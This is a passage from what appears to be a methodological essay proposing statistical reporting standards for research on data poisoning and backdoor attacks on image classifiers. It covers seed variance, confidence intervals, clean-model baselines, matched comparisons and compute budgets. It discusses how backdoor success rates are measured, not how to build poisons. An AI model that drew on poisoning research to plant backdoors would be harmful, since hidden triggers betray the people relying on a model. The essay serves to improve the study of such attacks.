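Repeating eight of the 32 undefended runs once, each with a new seed, would increase their total compute by a quarter and estimate the typical standard deviation between seeds to within roughly 25%. If each repeat trains the student on the same data as the original run, the estimate includes only the victim's randomness.

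Image studies have the same gap, even though their victims take little compute to train. The main results of Tajalli and colleagues give one backdoor success rate per combination of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, without an interval. They mark rates below 60% and warn that a backdoor may look well hidden only because the network failed to learn it. They marked an attack that scored 58.7% on CIFAR-100, but not two that scored 60.2% and 61.0% on Imagenette. One of those two was WaNet, whose success rate had varied by 36 points between seeds in their own check on CIFAR-10. A new seed could easily move such results across the 60% threshold and change how a reader interprets the other measurements.

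### A reporting standard

These problems suggest what a paper on poisoning should report.

Researchers should report each recipe's success rate separately, with an interval and all of the victim's settings. An average over recipes depends on which ones they included and can hide a setting in which the attack fails.

Papers should report both levels of variance. The standard error computed from case averages shows how precisely the experiment measures the attack's average success, and the variance between runs within a case shows how predictable the outcome is for a given set of poisons. Publishing the outcome of every run, which takes only a small file, lets other researchers calculate both and carry out paired tests like the one the MobileNetV2 figures needed.

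The same file should also include each run's margin, which gives more information than a success or failure. If the margins are normally distributed, a researcher can estimate the success probability from their mean and standard deviation. For the same precision, this takes about 64% as many runs as counting successes when the true rate is 50%, and only about 39% as many when it is 97.7%. These savings depend on normality, which Coakley and Gundersen often did not find in whole-test-set performance, so researchers should use margins in addition to the counts.

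A paper should also state the attack's success under the worst recipe tested, since a victim may well use it. But the lowest of several noisy results tends to be too low. If five recipes all have a true success rate of 50% and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest measurement will average about 44%. Measuring success again on new victims trained with the apparent worst recipe removes this bias.

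Every target also needs a baseline, which is how often clean models trained with the same recipe give it the attacker's label. Without the baseline, a reader can't tell the effect of the poisons from an error the victim might have made anyway. For 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and attacker's label in Xu and colleagues' main experiment, at least one of 100 clean networks gave the target that label at the end of training. Half their targets were unusually hard to classify, so this would happen less often in a random sample. Researchers should measure the baseline again for each recipe, because a recipe that changes accuracy can also change the baseline.

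A paper that compares attacks should test them all on the same cases. Suppose two attacks each have a standard error of 12 points, and their success rates across cases have a correlation of 0.6. The standard error of the difference is then 11 points with matched cases and 17 with separate ones. The attacks should also share victim seeds, so that none benefits from a lucky choice. Sharing seeds will probably reduce the noise much less than matching cases, because Summers and Dinneen's experiments suggest that even a tiny change early in training can make two runs from the same seed very different.

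The obvious objection to running many trials is the compute required. Schwarzschild and colleagues call their 100 trials a compromise between thoroughness and practicality, and they cut the number to 25 for training from scratch on TinyImageNet. Xu and colleagues report up to 1 hour and 40 minutes for a CIFAR-10 attack from scratch, so their 72,000 runs could have taken as many as 120,000 GPU-hours. Few groups have that much compute, so a standard that required it would leave most papers unchanged.

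A much smaller experiment can cover the essentials. On CIFAR-10, a researcher could craft poisons for 40 random cases and train three victims on each, two with a default recipe and one with a recipe that changes a setting likely to matter, such as augmentation. Ten clean networks per recipe would supply baselines for all 40 targets, because a single clean network can classify every target. This requires 140 training runs, compared with the 80 that Geiping and colleagues used for each CIFAR-10 result.

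At a success rate of 50% and a correlation of 0.64, the standard error under the default recipe would be about 7 points, compared with 13 for ten cases with eight victims each. If the second recipe affects all targets about equally, a change of roughly 12 points or more would be distinguishable from noise. That is too coarse to detect small effects of learning rate or batch size, but it would easily have been enough to detect the drops of 41 points or more in the 2021 reruns.

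If a model is too expensive to train twice, researchers can repeat the experiment on a smaller model or with a shorter fine-tuning run, using the same kind of poisons. The paper should describe the large run as a single sample and report the spread of the smaller runs separately, since the large model's results may vary by a different amount.
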